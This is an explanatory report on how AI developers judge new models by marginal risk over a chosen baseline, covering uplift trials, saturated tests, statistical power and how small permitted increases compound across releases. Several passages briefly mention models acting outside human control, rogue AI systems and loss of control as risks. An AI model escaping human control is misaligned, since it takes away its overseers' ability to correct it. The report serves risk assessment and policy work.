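# Judging new AI models by their added risk over existing models

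## Marginal risk, absolute risk and the choice of baseline

Before each release, companies that build advanced AI models must decide whether the new model is too dangerous to release. The most serious concerns are help with biological weapons, attacks on critical computer networks, and models acting outside human control. Because nobody can reliably quantify a model's total risk, developers increasingly estimate how much risk it would add to what already exists, which researchers call marginal risk. Marginal risk depends heavily on what the developer chooses to compare the model with.

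In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, and its developer cannot recall it. While checking how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous work in biology requires, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the results. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, which people can use only through the company's service. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

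Those scores support different answers depending on the question. Someone who asks whether the model is safe will notice that it comes close to expert level in a subject where misuse could kill many people, and that its release is permanent. If the question is whether it is much worse than what exists, the two rival models suggest that withholding it would have denied an attacker very little. Both answers can be right, because three equally capable models may all be tolerable or all be dangerous, and comparing them with each other can't establish which. OpenAI also had evidence on the first question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that the company fine-tuned versions of the model for misuse and reported that these stayed below the level it classes as high capability.

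*Absolute risk* is the total risk that a model, or all models together, poses. *Marginal risk* is the difference in risk that a model makes relative to a stated *baseline*, the situation or model with which the developer compares it:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk at the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, makes the same distinction between absolute risk, which is a total, and marginal risk, which is a difference. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, so two developers who choose different baselines can report very different marginal risks for the same model without either making an error.

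The word "absolute" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, that is, as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An increase stated this way is still a marginal risk.

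A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a *safety framework*, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, by October 2025. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability named in advance, the developer must add stronger *safeguards*, such as filters against misuse and protection of the model's parameters against theft. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), members of the Forum, an association of large developers, then judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is acceptable. A developer can make a comparison at either stage, by defining the threshold as an increase over existing tools or by weighing the remaining risk against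 the risk other models already pose.

### The possible baselines

Developers and outside evaluators have at least five baselines to choose from.

| Baseline | Fixed or moving | What a difference from it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: a person with books, colleagues and a search engine | Fixed, as far as AI goes | Everything the model adds to what people can do without AI |
| The technology of a past year, such as 2023 | Fixed | What the model adds to the tools of that year |
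| The developer's previous model | Moving | The step from one release to the next |
| A competitor's model | Moving | The developer's lead or lag in risk against one rival |
| The riskiest model now available | Moving | What the release adds to the worst option already open to people |

Williams and colleagues give examples of several baselines. Britain's AI Security Institute used the previous model as its baseline in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one. Evaluators also compare models with human performance on the same task, as OpenAI did with its expert score in the biology test.

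A *fixed baseline*, such as the world of 2023, stays the same from release to release. A *moving baseline*, such as the previous model, a rival's model or the riskiest model, changes as new models are released. With a fixed baseline, a limit on added risk also limits total risk, because the developer always subtracts the same amount. With a moving baseline, the amount subtracted can grow, so a limit on added risk does not limit total risk.

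The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both fixed and moving baselines. A standard from a past year is clear and consistent, but it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals ignore it, and it doesn't adapt when real-world threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline does adapt, but it could allow *risk creep*, a rise in total risk through increases that each looked acceptable. The Forum uses "marginal risk" only for comparisons with a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues also use it for comparisons with a fixed one, such as the models of 2023. This broader usage is clearer, since both methods subtract one risk from another.

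Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A *pre-AI baseline* excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only 2023-level technology. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The term "pre-AI" is a little loose, because people in 2023 could already use chatbots and download Meta's LLaMA, though that year's models were weak by present standards. In practice, the pre-AI baseline stays fixed while the post-AI baseline changes as new models are released. The choice of baseline could decide whether gpt-oss-120b is judged to add much risk. It adds almost none compared with Kimi K2, but it might add a good deal compared with a novice using a search engine, though the test scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

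Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify whether they used marginal or absolute risk. Alaga and Chen ask developers to name the baseline, to be more open about the factors behind a risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of a shared baseline as an unresolved difficulty for developers.

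Different baselines can give very different risk figures even when everyone measures perfectly. A calculation in the discussion of an online post, *marginal risk is bs*, concerns several companies that are each trying to build a superintelligent AI. The risk of catastrophe is 86.4% with two companies and 89.28% with three, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. These figures follow if each company has an 80% chance of success and there is a 90% chance that success by any of them leads to catastrophe. One company alone would create a risk of 72%. Each of the three could truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.88 points by using the other two as its baseline, but the three reported risks would add up to less than a tenth of the total. The numbers are invented, and participants in the discussion noted that the calculation ignores any chance of the companies coordinating, but it still shows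 that when several companies can each cause the same disaster, their marginal risks need not add up to the absolute risk.

### From open-weight models to every release

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through an argument about open-weight models. Around the start of 2024, governments were deciding how to treat these models. An American executive order had required the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks, and the European Union had partly exempted them from the obligations in its AI Act. Critics of open release warned of disinformation, scams and bioweapons. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and others, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to consider the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or pre-existing technologies.

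Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the advice into a six-step procedure. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second and third steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences that society already has against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the addition, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

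Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and could easily get round any guardrails. Both judgements date from February 2024 and concern models far weaker than today's. Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models and defences changed.

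Their baseline could be the status quo or a hypothetical alternative, such as the same model released only through a company's own service. They acknowledged that the procedure cannot weigh benefits against risks, and for that reason said it was not a complete framework for release decisions. They also acknowledged that it covers only dangers people have already thought of and does not bring about the coordination among companies that some defences need. Developers who release a model only because its marginal risk is small are relying on the concept more than the people who introduced it to the debate did.

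The concept has since spread from open-weight models to frontier models of every kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most mature safety-critical industries check systems against criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance, whereas many frontier AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk.

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, also uses the term "marginal risk". In the second and newest edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues discuss it mainly under open-weight models. They present it as one possible approach that is complex in practice, and cite Alaga and Chen for the warning that small increases can compound. Their glossary uses both kinds of baseline. They define marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models or other technologies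 already pose, which is a post-AI baseline. They define an uplift study as an experiment on how people perform a task with and without a model, and their example of the comparison condition is internet access without AI, which is a pre-AI baseline. Yet they call the result of such a study the model's "marginal contribution", so a reader of both entries could easily mistake a gain over the internet for a gain over existing models.

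The vocabulary of marginal risk has developed faster than the evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues had found the same question unanswered two years earlier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

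### The case for comparing

One reason to compare a new model's risk with a baseline is to isolate what a decision changes. An open model may recite accurate facts about pandemic pathogens, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same facts are on the public internet. Blocking the model would leave the danger about the same and give up the model's benefits. Koessler and colleagues accept this reasoning for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a rogue AI system, the risk without AI is zero, so a comparison with a world without AI gives the absolute risk.

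The argument favours using the world as it would be without the release as the baseline. A comparison with 2023 does not isolate the effect of a decision made in 2026, because it attributes to the new model abilities that earlier models had already spread. The world without the release may include the developer's own earlier models, and perhaps models that rivals are about to launch, but Koessler and colleagues regard both questions as unsettled. If companies did count their rivals' expected models, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

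The other reason is that differences in risk are easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and Williams and colleagues note that there is little evidence for estimating their probability. The same difficulty arises with more ordinary systems. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often they can't score either system against the correct outcomes, because those outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known. People may also regard the old process as safe only by convention. The organisations can still compare the two systems with each other.

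Comparing a new model with existing ones can show whether it adds risk without an estimate of the total risk, but not how much it adds. The risk of a biological attack depends on how many people attempt one, how likely each is to succeed and how many people would die. Tests of a model bear on the chance of success. If the model raises that chance and the other two quantities stay the same, the risk goes up, whatever those quantities are. But whether it adds ten expected deaths or ten thousand depends on those quantities, which nobody knows. A developer who calls the increase small has either estimated them or treated a small difference in test scores as a small difference in risk.

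The date of the comparison also matters, because a comparison on release day misses later changes in a model's risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more feasible wherever users could get past its safeguards. Later fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards further.

The main objection, raised by Alaga and Chen and by Williams and colleagues, is that small increases in risk add up. When each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, many models in a row can pass review because each adds little, while the total risk rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

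## How the baseline enters the testing of a new model

Whether a new model's added risk counts as small depends on how the developer measures it. For misuse, the most direct method is an uplift study, or *uplift trial*, in which some people have the model and others have different tools. *Uplift* is how much better the people with the model do. Measured uplift can be zero or negative, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label partly because it suggests an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

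### The steps of an uplift trial

Researchers start with a threat, such as a person without laboratory training who wants to make a biological weapon. They then choose a task that stands in for part of what that person would have to do, so the task covers only some of the routes to harm. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One of them warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

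The participants are students, biologists or security professionals, because real attackers don't volunteer. Their skill with AI matters as well as their skill at the task. One interviewee expected a person who had never used AI to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

The researchers then randomly divide the participants into groups. One group works with the new model. The comparison group, usually called the control group, works with other tools, which are the trial's baseline. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except their tools, so a difference in their results measures the difference between the tools. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers chose very different comparison groups. Some allowed only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software.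 Every comparison group has some tools. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had code-completion software before AI assistants arrived. A study of those assistants therefore measures what they add to the older software.

At the end of a trial, the researchers compare an outcome, such as the share of people who finished the task or the number of serious mistakes they made. Working out what the difference implies about risk is the least certain step, because a trial gives evidence only about the chance that an attack succeeds. A trial also shows how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how well they will use it in a few years. One interviewee complained that people often confuse the two questions.

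Developers can act without settling these questions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. The model's test results had improved, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. To make that decision, Anthropic had to judge what the tests had failed to rule out, but it did not have to estimate the risk.

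### One result against two baselines

Suppose that three groups attempt the same task. In the group with web search alone, 10% succeed. With the developer's previous model 30% succeed, and with the new model 36%. The new model's uplift is then either of two numbers:

uplift over web search = 36% − 10% = 26 percentage points

uplift over the previous model = 36% − 30% = 6 percentage points

If the developer's rule were to release no model with an uplift above 10 points, the new model would fail with web search as the baseline but pass with the previous model as the baseline. The previous model would also have failed against web search, with an uplift of 20 points.

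Which number matters depends on what the developer can still change. If the previous model will stay available regardless, withholding the new one prevents only the last 6 points. If the developer could withdraw both models or strengthen the safeguards on both, it could prevent up to 26 points.

The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 26-point difference, and almost 1,000 to have the same chance of detecting the 6-point one. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. A developer who uses the previous model as the baseline will therefore often find no statistically significant difference, even when a real difference exists.

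### What recent trials found

The largest public trial of how AI affects beginners in this kind of biology took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone through five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

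Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

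These results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a beginner could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial provides no evidence about marginal risk over existing models. Its baseline was the internet without AI, and participants could switch freely among three companies' models, so the results cannot be used to compare one model with another.

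The trial established how well beginners do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that this baseline will make later results easier to interpret, such as an uplift of 15 points in a future trial.

Developers' own trials are smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, which had compared groups of eight to ten people with and without its model. Anthropic has since run trials that include an earlier model as a baseline, and it publishes the results in the system cards that accompany its new models.

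Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one such trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Six of them had only the internet, ten worked with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did better than the internet-only group, and Anthropic calls only this second difference significant.

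This trial has both of the baselines in the invented example, and people with the new model averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than people with the previous model. That difference is uncertain. In an earlier trial, ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the people with its successor. They had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With groups of about ten, a gap of one failure could easily come from the schedule or from who happened to take part.

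Anthropic also judged the result against a fixed threshold, which needs no comparison group. It would have considered the model's performance notable if the plans had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but the average was well above that. Nobody in the trial produced a complete plan. If the graders had recorded only success or failure, every group would have scored zero, and the uplift would have been zero against any baseline. Someone with a perfect plan would still have had to carry it out, which Anthropic notes is difficult for experts.

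In another trial from the same system card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic describes no comparison group. The baseline was the previous generation of models, and it entered only through the graders, who judged the results to be consistent with those of earlier models.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found a significant uplift, but the baseline group was very small, and nobody used an earlier model.

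In the exercise that worried Anthropic most, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled in using AI, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

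All six pairs had Mythos 5, so the exercise compared people rather than tools. It can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without AI, or whether Mythos Preview would already have closed the gap, in which case the new model would add little. The graders supplied a rough baseline by estimating that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The result is still worrying as a measure of what people can do with the model, but it provides little evidence of how much of that ability is new.

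### Why an AI-free comparison is getting harder

The baseline set by an "internet only" comparison group can change while its label stays the same, because the internet changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now include AI and that AI produces much online content, so people in the comparison group may get help from AI without opening a chatbot. Suppose that in the invented example, AI answers in search results raise the web-search group's success rate from 10% to 20%. The new model's uplift over web search then falls from 26 percentage points to 16, although the model is as capable as before.

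Participants in the comparison group can also cheat by opening a chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. AI help that reaches the comparison group, whether through search results or cheating, tends to make the measured uplift too small. A developer who relies on the figure will then underestimate what the model adds to a world without AI.

Hong and colleagues showed that researchers could still keep AI out in 2025, with some effort. They gave participants laptops and phones, and used filters on the devices and the network to block chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted that they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Researchers have far less control outside a supervised laboratory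 like this one, when they observe people in their normal working lives over weeks or months. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and a clean comparison.

One interviewee said that people also change: if researchers repeated a trial with the same participants six months later, they would perform differently because they would be more used to AI. If practice raised their success rate with the new model from 36% to 45%, the model's uplift over web search would grow by 9 points with no change to the model. A developer who compares this year's uplift with last year's could mistake people's growing skill for a difference between models, or miss a real difference because the comparison group had improved too.

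Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving the comparison group an old model, but a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and outside researchers may not learn of the change. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher whose team noticed, while planning an experiment, that a public model had begun to refuse more requests. The team could no longer get the earlier version. Interviewees wanted developers to keep fixed versions available for the length of a study. They also suggested standard sets of tools for comparison groups, and letting participants admit after each trial, without penalty, that they had used AI.

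Paskov and colleagues warn that even a perfectly preserved old baseline may no longer reflect realistic conditions. But updating it can hide a large, gradual change in what people can do, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

### Anthropic's 2023 baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets a fixed baseline for its capability threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

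Without a fixed baseline date, the existence of one dangerous model could keep a more capable one below the threshold. If the first model could already replace the specialists, a team with access to it would no longer need to recruit a specialist. On a literal reading, the next model would then fall below the threshold, because it would not enable anything that would otherwise require one. With a baseline of 2023, both models count as crossing the threshold.

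The footnote applies only to this threshold. The policy's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and includes no date. Anthropic's practice seems broader than the footnote. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that the company used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it measures chemical and biological uplift relative to the tools of 2023.

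None of the trials in the two system cards reproduces the 2023 baseline exactly. A person in 2023 had chatbots, which the internet-only groups of 2026 were not supposed to use, but lacked whatever AI has since added to the internet. An internet-only group is a reasonable substitute if the chatbots of 2023 were little help with the task. If they were some help, the trial overstates the uplift over 2023, while AI in search results makes the trial understate it. Anthropic has to judge how much these differences matter, so the baseline serves mainly as a rule for interpreting the evidence.

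### Tests that no longer separate models

Trials are too slow for most release decisions. According to METR, developers usually plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing training. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks of laboratory work, so a developer that wanted to test against the best available model would have had to change the baseline during the trial. The METR article proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later.

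The quicker tests put questions or tasks directly to the model, with no human participants. They are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between models, but only while there is room for scores to rise. If a model from 2023 scored 40% on a test, the developer's previous model 95% and its new model 97%, the new model's lead over its predecessor would be 2 points and could not have exceeded 5, however much more capable it was. Its lead over the 2023 model would be 57 points and could not have exceeded 60. Researchers call a test *saturated* when scores are this close to the maximum. A saturated test makes every new model look only slightly better than a moving baseline, while the lead over a fixed baseline stays large but stops growing.

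Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. While models did worse than experts, developers could cite their low scores to help rule out danger. They can no longer make that argument when models outscore experts. High scores don't prove danger, though, and Hong and colleagues' results show how far laboratory performance can lag behind test scores. The expert scores are also open to doubt. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI tests and found shortcomings in how researchers had established them.

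Scores near the top of a test can fall when a model improves. An outside panel of specialists who probed both Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5 more capable overall. But on two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 out of 1, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 and 0.94. By those scores alone, the new model's marginal risk would be negative. Anthropic attributes the lower scores to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned marks, and does not regard the drop as a real loss of ability.

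One remedy is a test without a maximum score. In a programming task that Anthropic uses to assess AI research skills, the score is how many times faster a model can make a piece of code run. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. A pass mark of 200 would have shown only that Opus 4.6 failed and Mythos Preview passed, and with a pass mark of 4 both would have passed. But with an experimental set of supporting tools, Opus 4.6 reached 427. Better tools can therefore raise the score more than a newer model does, so a comparison is fair only if both models have equally good tools.

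Developers can also score the same answers differently. In June 2026, Anthropic added two measures to a test in which models predict how genetic sequences will behave and design new ones, because the measures showed the differences between recent models more clearly. It set no level of concern for either, so they can help show which model is ahead but not whether any model has become too capable.

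## How permitted increases add up over many releases

A developer who can measure only the difference between two models can still limit that difference. The simplest rule of this kind lets a release pass if it is at most a certain amount riskier than the one before. That amount is the *tolerance*, or t. If R(n) is the annual chance of a catastrophe once release n is out, and R(0) is the chance before the first review, release n passes if

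R(n) − R(n−1) ≤ t

No single step can be larger than t. Adding up the steps gives the most that the rule allows after n releases:

R(n) ≤ R(0) + n × t

This ceiling rises by t with every release, and the rule does not limit the number of releases. A long enough series of passing releases can therefore raise the risk above any level that people would refuse to accept.

### Eighteen releases that all pass

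In an invented example, the annual risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.10%, and the tolerance for each release is an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The developer makes 18 releases in three years, and each adds the full 0.05 points. The risk is 0.15% after the first release, 0.20% after the second and 1.00% after the eighteenth. It has grown tenfold, although every release passed its review. The reviewers of the last release compared 1.00% with 0.95% and correctly found an increase of 0.05 points.

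Now suppose the developer uses a fixed baseline, comparing every release with the original 0.10% and allowing a total increase of 0.30 points. Release 6 brings the risk to 0.40% and just passes. Release 7 would bring it to 0.45%, which is 0.35 points above the baseline, so it fails.

A developer might instead set the tolerance at 20% of the current risk. This rule starts as the strictest, allowing the first release to add only 0.02 points, but the tolerance grows with the risk. From release 7 onwards, each release may add more than 0.05 points. Release 18 alone may add 0.44 points, more than four times the initial risk, bringing the total to about 2.7%.

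| Rule | Annual risk after 6 releases | After 12 | After 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, tolerance of 0.05 points | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| Moving baseline, tolerance of 20% of current risk | 0.30% | 0.89% | 2.66% |
| Fixed baseline, total allowance of 0.30 points | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The last row assumes that after release 7 fails, the developer releases only models that keep the risk at 0.40%. The fixed baseline and the 0.05-point tolerance allow the same risk for the first year, so a good record over a few releases is little evidence of how much risk a rule will eventually allow.

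Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. This happens when the tolerance is a percentage of the existing risk. When the tolerance is set in percentage points, risk grows linearly unless releases become more frequent. This is another reason to follow the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to state permitted increases as absolute amounts, although linear growth also eventually exceeds any limit.

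Small percentage gains are easy to accept. Raman and colleagues give a 10% increase in a measure such as accuracy as an example of a change that is detectable but not significant. Ten such increases, compounded, would raise a model's accuracy from 30% to 78%. The researchers do advise evaluators to treat small gains as a reason to test further, but that prevents risk creep only if someone tracks the total increase across releases.

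The example is a worst case because every release uses the full tolerance. Real releases may add less risk, and some may reduce it, though the rule doesn't require any to do so. The final risk depends on the average change per release. If nine of the 18 releases each added 0.05 points and the other nine each removed 0.05, the risk would finish where it began.

A moving baseline can also make the review itself less strict. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing how thoroughly an open-weight model is reviewed on how it compares with the best closed models. Releases that surpass the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by companies and the open-weight community. As the frontier advances, a model that would once have needed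 the full audit will qualify for the light review with the same capabilities. This makes sense as long as an attacker could use the stronger closed models anyway. But as Raman and colleagues point out, companies can withdraw closed models quickly. If they did so, or protected them better, the open model would still be available, but the comparison that justified its light review would no longer hold.

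### Splitting a jump, and adding developers

With a tolerance of 0.05 points per release, a model that adds 0.20 points of risk fails, but four successive models that add 0.05 points each all pass and raise the risk by the same total. If the tolerance is t, a developer can make a forbidden increase of size J by dividing it equally among at least J/t releases. Four releases take about six months from first to last if they are two months apart, and three weeks if they are a week apart. Because the rule limits the increase per release, a developer who releases more often may raise the risk faster. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since companies have commercial reasons to ship small, frequent updates. If each model is instead compared with a fixed baseline, splitting the increase makes no difference, because the fourth model is still 0.20 points above that baseline.

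With smaller steps, the developer may notice misuse of the first two models in time to cancel the third, whereas a single jump gives no such warning. But this works only if enough time passes between releases for harm to show, and if somebody is looking for it. For rare catastrophes, even years without an incident may reveal little about the risk.

Risk can rise faster when several developers follow the same rule. Suppose three companies each make 18 releases in three years, and each compares its new model with the riskiest one available from any company. Each release can then raise the baseline for all three. After 54 releases the risk could be 2.80%, and every model would still have passed its review. If each company instead compared its new model with its own previous one, each company's models would reach 1.00%. The chance of at least one catastrophe a year would then be about 3.0%, up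 from 0.3% at the start, if the three risks were independent. At the pace of summer 2025, when four frontier models came out in eight weeks, 18 releases would take 36 weeks.

Whether the developers' risks add up depends on the type of danger. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models, each with a 1% chance of causing disaster, that could together double the chance to 2%. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is slightly lower, at 1.99%. It is well below 2% if both companies rely on the same flawed method, because the models would then tend to fail together, and above 2% if the two models could make each other more dangerous. For deliberate misuse, a second model may add almost no risk if attackers already know of an equally dangerous one and can easily use it.

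Accidents increase with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and harm to users' mental health. If a new model has the same chance of harming each user as the existing model but twice as many users, the expected harm doubles. A review that compared only the risk per user would show no added risk.

Increases can also add up across kinds of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that safety frameworks mostly assess each kind separately and often do not specify how to combine them. If a tolerance of 0.05 points applied separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, one release could add almost 0.15 points in total and still pass all three reviews.

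### Steps too small to detect

The reviewers in these examples knew the risks exactly, but in practice they have to estimate them, and small increases are the hardest to detect. Suppose a developer tests each new model against the previous one in an uplift trial with 75 people per group, about the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. If 20% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the previous model and 25% with the new one, the trial has about an 11% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, by the usual approximation. After five increases of this size, the success rate is 45%. A single trial comparing the fifth new model with the original would have about a 92% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 45%.

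If the developer recruits new participants and runs a separate trial at each step, there is about a 60% chance that none of the five trials shows a significant increase, even though people's chance of success more than doubles over the five steps.

The reports would be accurate, but they would not show that the models were equally dangerous. By convention, a difference is significant if two identical models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Identical models therefore produce a non-significant result about 95% of the time. In the invented trial, two models that really differ by 5 points produce one about 89% of the time. Because these probabilities are so close, a non-significant result is very little evidence that the models are the same. A reviewer who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 52% confident that the models are the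 same.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in favour of it, which scientists often forget. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, discuss projects that repeated earlier studies and counted it as a success when neither the original nor the repeat found a significant effect. They point out that researchers can virtually always achieve this by using small enough samples. A developer who releases every model unless a trial shows a significant increase in risk has the same perverse incentive to run small trials, because they make the model more likely to pass.

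The range of differences that fit the data is more informative than whether the difference is statistically significant. If 15 of 75 people succeeded in each group, the measured difference would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13 percentage points worse to 13 better. When Hong and colleagues compared completion of the core laboratory tasks with and without AI, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Significance can also depend on which participants are included. The AI group's advantage in cell culture just missed significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

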